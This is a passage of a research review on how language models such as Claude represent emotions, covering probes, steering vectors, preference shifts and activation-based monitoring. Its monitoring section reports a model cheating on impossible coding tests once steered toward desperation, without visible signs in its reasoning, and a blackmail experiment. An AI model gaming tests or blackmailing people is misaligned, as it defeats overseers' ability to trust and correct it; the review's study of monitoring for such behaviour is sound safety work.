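The 0.87 correlation may overstate how well vector activity at the colon predicts the emotion of a particular reply. The "loving" vector rises at the colon for all eight prompts, whatever the user's emotion. If the calculation pools all the vectors, a vector that is always high on Claude's side of the conversation raises the correlation even if it can't distinguish one reply from another. The study also measures the reply's emotion by the activity of the same vectors while Claude writes, without human readers judging the text.

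This result comes from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It concerns position in the text and doesn't show whether detection happens in earlier layers than categorization.

The base models Keeman tested detected emotion as well as the tuned ones, but assistant training changed which emotion vectors are active in Claude at the colon just before a reply. "Brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" are more active after training, and "playful" and "exuberant" are less active. The difference grows in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers reflect the tone of the coming reply.

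### An emotion for the current phrase

Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the current phrase or the one about to follow. They don't persist the way sadness does in a person who has just received terrible news and then reads a cheerful sentence. In one conversation, the "calm" vector is essentially inactive throughout a user's excited message full of exclamation marks, then becomes active at the colon before Claude's measured reply and during the reply itself. Sofroniew and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that when Claude writes a story, the vectors reflect the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's own role at the end.

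The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that these vectors might not capture. They generated dialogues that begin by describing a character's emotion. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or talks or writes about something else. They then trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had.

On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 71 percent of the time for openly expressed emotions and 76 percent for hidden ones. Random guessing would be right 7 percent of the time. The probe did worst, at 39 percent, when the character discussed a neutral topic. That condition comes closest to testing for a lasting state, because the conversation itself contains few clues.

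The probe then failed on a large collection of natural documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and even they activated it very weakly. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Keeman's detection probes, trained on one person's vignettes, could have the same kind of problem.

Despite this failure, the model might still represent a lasting state in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it might use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens whenever it becomes relevant.

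### Why a user's emotion stays readable

Zhang and Zhong report an apparently opposite result. They had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B write replies of up to 512 tokens to emotional comments. They then used a probe to predict the user's emotion from the activation at a single token of the reply and that token's position. The emotion stayed detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

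Both findings can be true because they concern different measurements. An emotion vector is one fixed direction, whereas a trained probe can use anything that distinguishes replies to angry users from replies to happy ones. Three hundred tokens into a reply, a model might still be explaining how to file a complaint, and that text alone suggests that the user was angry. Zhang and Zhong offer a similar explanation, that assistants keep up a calming or explanatory tone after a negative message. They don't report how well a classifier could recover the user's emotion from the words of the reply alone, so it is unclear how much the activations add.

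The model can also represent the user's emotion without expressing it. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues, choosing each speaker's emotion independently, and computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. For a given emotion, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker. The "angry" vector from the stories can therefore be inactive while Claude writes a calm reply, even though another direction represents the user's anger.

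Steering experiments support the distinction between current-speaker and other-speaker emotion vectors. Adding the current-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude write as if it were frightened, while adding the other-speaker vector made it reassure the user.

Attention offers another way to keep the emotion available. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, looked for the attention heads that bring emotional information to the final token. A head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part. The researchers used pairs such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten". They copied one head's final-token output from the "delicious" run into the "rotten" run and computed

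recovery = (D_patched − D_rotten) / (D_delicious − D_rotten),

where D is the score of the emotion word the model favours after "delicious" minus the score of the one it favours after "rotten". A recovery of 1 means that this head alone restores the original answer, and 0 means that it has no effect.

After a further selection step, they kept 4 to 20 heads in each of three models. They then strengthened the attention that these heads already gave to content words in long dialogues, where the emotional cue may come many turns before the end. In Gemma3-4B, the score for naming the emotion, averaged over ten emotions, rose from 52.3 to 59.9 out of 100. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered it to 45.6 on average. The other two models gained about three points.

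A few heads can thus help retrieve an earlier emotional cue when the model needs it. A model that works this way doesn't have to represent the emotion at every token in between.

### Changing what Claude prefers

A signal that predicts the reply might be a by-product of whatever produces it. To test whether emotion representations affect Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, then converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted scored 2465 and the fraud scored 583.

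The correlation between an activity's score and the activation of the "blissful" vector on its description was 0.71. For "hostile", it was −0.74. The researchers then split the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector to the descriptions in one group, in the middle layers only. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

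On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that leads its rival by D points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If Claude would otherwise choose two activities equally often, it would choose the steered one about 77 percent of the time after a rise of 212 points and about 15 percent of the time after a fall of 303 points.

The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors in all. The more strongly a vector's activity correlated with preference, the more adding it shifted preference (correlation 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect Claude's choices.

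It is less clear how they do so. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is a large change. At that strength, the "blissful" vector made Claude describe the fraud as brightening someone's day, without mentioning fraud. Some of the shift in preference may therefore come from Claude losing track of the activity. At a lower strength, Claude still mentioned the fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity", which looks more like a changed evaluation.

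The vectors may also represent something other than emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish representations of an emotion from those of the situations that usually accompany it. Steering would then work because the two overlap. The preference results don't rule this out, and much of their pattern follows valence. The more pleasant an emotion is, the more positively its vector's activity tends to correlate with preference.

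### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

In the preference experiment, the correlation between emotion vector activity and Claude's preferences hardly changes across layers, but adding the "blissful" or "hostile" vector has a strong effect only in the middle layers. Claude's preferences can therefore be read from emotion vectors even in layers where adding those vectors does little.

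In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in three models that accept text, sound and images. They collected 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions and three kinds of input, and trained linear probes at every layer. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the reading score measured how well probes trained on sound or images could identify the emotion in text.

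To measure steering, the researchers added an emotion direction at one layer while the model answered neutral prompts. A separate classifier then estimated how much more strongly the answers expressed that emotion. For Qwen, the researchers tested every layer and generated 16,800 answers. The table gives the best layers, with relative depth in brackets. Layers are numbered from 0, and relative depth here is the layer's number divided by the last layer's number.

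| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 |

Wang and colleagues also report that steering Qwen at layers other than the best reading layer was about 26 times as effective as steering at that layer, but this compares four layers with layer 27 alone. When only one layer was steered at a time, the effect at layer 18 was about seven times the effect at layer 27 (0.152 against 0.021). Both confidence intervals included zero in that test of 30 prompts, though joy also responded best at layer 18 in the larger sweep.

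The gap in the table also overstates the distance between reading and steering. Qwen's probe had reached 95 percent of its highest accuracy by layer 20, the layer where steering peaked. Keeman's categorization peaks can mislead in the same way.

Steering's failure in Qwen's last layers is more informative, because reading works best there. Wang and colleagues found that the emotion's word typically enters the model's top 50 output tokens at layer 23. After that, few layers remain in which an added direction could change the answer. Steering also had almost no effect in the first six layers.

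MiniCPM is the only one of the three models in which emotion is easiest to read at an early layer and easiest to steer at a later one, which is the order that matters most here. It is also the weakest case. When Wang and colleagues steered four of its layers at once towards joy, the effect was 0.022, indistinguishable from zero, so the location of its best steering layer may mean little.

Other studies support the distinction between reading and steering:

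- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports probes with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B for five families of concepts. Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate had almost no effect.
- In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at one layer changed the activations there, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

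The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure readability. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) chose layers by d′, which measures how far apart two groups lie relative to their spread and, unlike accuracy, has no ceiling. In its most successful setting, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89 percent of the improvement from steering at the best layer.

Probe performance and the separation between group averages can peak at very different layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes to recognize social media posts about self-harm. On one dataset, the probes' AUROC in Llama-3.2-3B kept rising until layer 27 of 28, while the separation between the group averages peaked at layer 14.

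A high probe score in an early layer therefore doesn't show that the model acts on the signal. None of these experiments altered Keeman's detection signal in layers 3 to 6, so its role in the output is unknown. Steering there might not change the output even if the model normally uses the signal, because later layers can cancel an artificial addition. Removing the signal and measuring how the reply changes would be a better test.

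### Monitoring emotional content

Activations can reveal emotion representations that aren't apparent in the text. In a coding task where no honest solution could pass all the tests, steering Claude towards "desperate" raised its rate of cheating from 30 to 100 percent, but the written reasoning in the example that Sofroniew and colleagues published shows no clear sign of desperation. They suggest monitoring emotion vectors during use, so that strong activity for desperation or anger triggers closer checks or human review. Anthropic has already used emotion probes in its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which is different from monitoring live conversations.

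An early detection probe would suit the separate task of flagging emotional messages that contain no emotion words. It could also take little compute, because detection in the tuned Gemma-2-9B reaches its ceiling after about a tenth of the layers, and a separate filter could stop there. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) supports using probes as a first filter before a check that takes more compute. Its probes for conversations with serious potential consequences averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on kinds of data that were not in their training set.

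A filter that uses a probe for emotional significance to find people in distress would flag many harmless messages. Joy is emotionally significant too, so the probe should respond to a wedding as well as a bereavement. Finding people in distress would require another step that identifies the emotion, or at least its valence.

Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages come from people in danger, and a probe catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Of the 2,093 messages it flags, fewer than one in twenty would come from someone in danger. Keeman's sets contain equal numbers of emotional and neutral texts, so the near-perfect scores on them don't show how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use.

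An early probe could also miss danger that only the context reveals. In the Tylenol overdose example, Claude's "terrified" vector responded mainly in later layers. In a similar message about back pain, activation of the "afraid" vector at the colon rose with the dose, while activation of the "calm" vector fell. A monitor for this kind of danger should therefore read the middle or late layers at the colon, because the model has processed the whole message by then. No one has tested whether a general detection probe would also miss the overdose in early layers.

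The self-harm study gives a more realistic picture of probe errors. Keeman's detection probe is perfect by layer 4 of the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, but the best self-harm probe for the same model came from the final layer and reached an AUROC of only 0.81 on one dataset. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that the probes often missed figurative language and wrongly flagged mental health advocacy and descriptions of other people's crises. The self-harm directions in the first and last thirds of each model were also poorly aligned, so a monitor can't simply reuse an early direction in a late layer.

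A monitor must also read the right tokens. Claude's usual emotion vectors mostly track the current speaker's emotions, so during a reply they could miss the user's distress. Triggering an alarm from a single token is also risky, because Hollowell found that at least 52 percent of the emotion vectors in the base Gemma 2 27B activated most strongly on tokens that carry no concept, such as punctuation. Averaging over a phrase might reduce these false alarms, but it could also weaken a brief, real signal.

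Probes are harder to use in live services. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a more basic problem. Serving software processes many users' requests together and keeps changing which rows of activations belong to which user. The paper's software tracks the rows correctly, but anyone using it must supply their own trained probes.

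Evidence that emotion vectors could warn of bad behaviour in deployment is still limited. In the blackmail experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, the "desperate" vector was more active before replies to the prompts that led to more blackmail, but the test used only six versions of an artificial scenario. Keeman's results come from short texts, not conversations with people in crisis. A trial could run an early probe and a later one alongside an ordinary text classifier, with clinicians rating samples of flagged and unflagged messages. It would need strict privacy rules, because a probe that finds vulnerable users could also make it easier to manipulate them or put them under surveillance.
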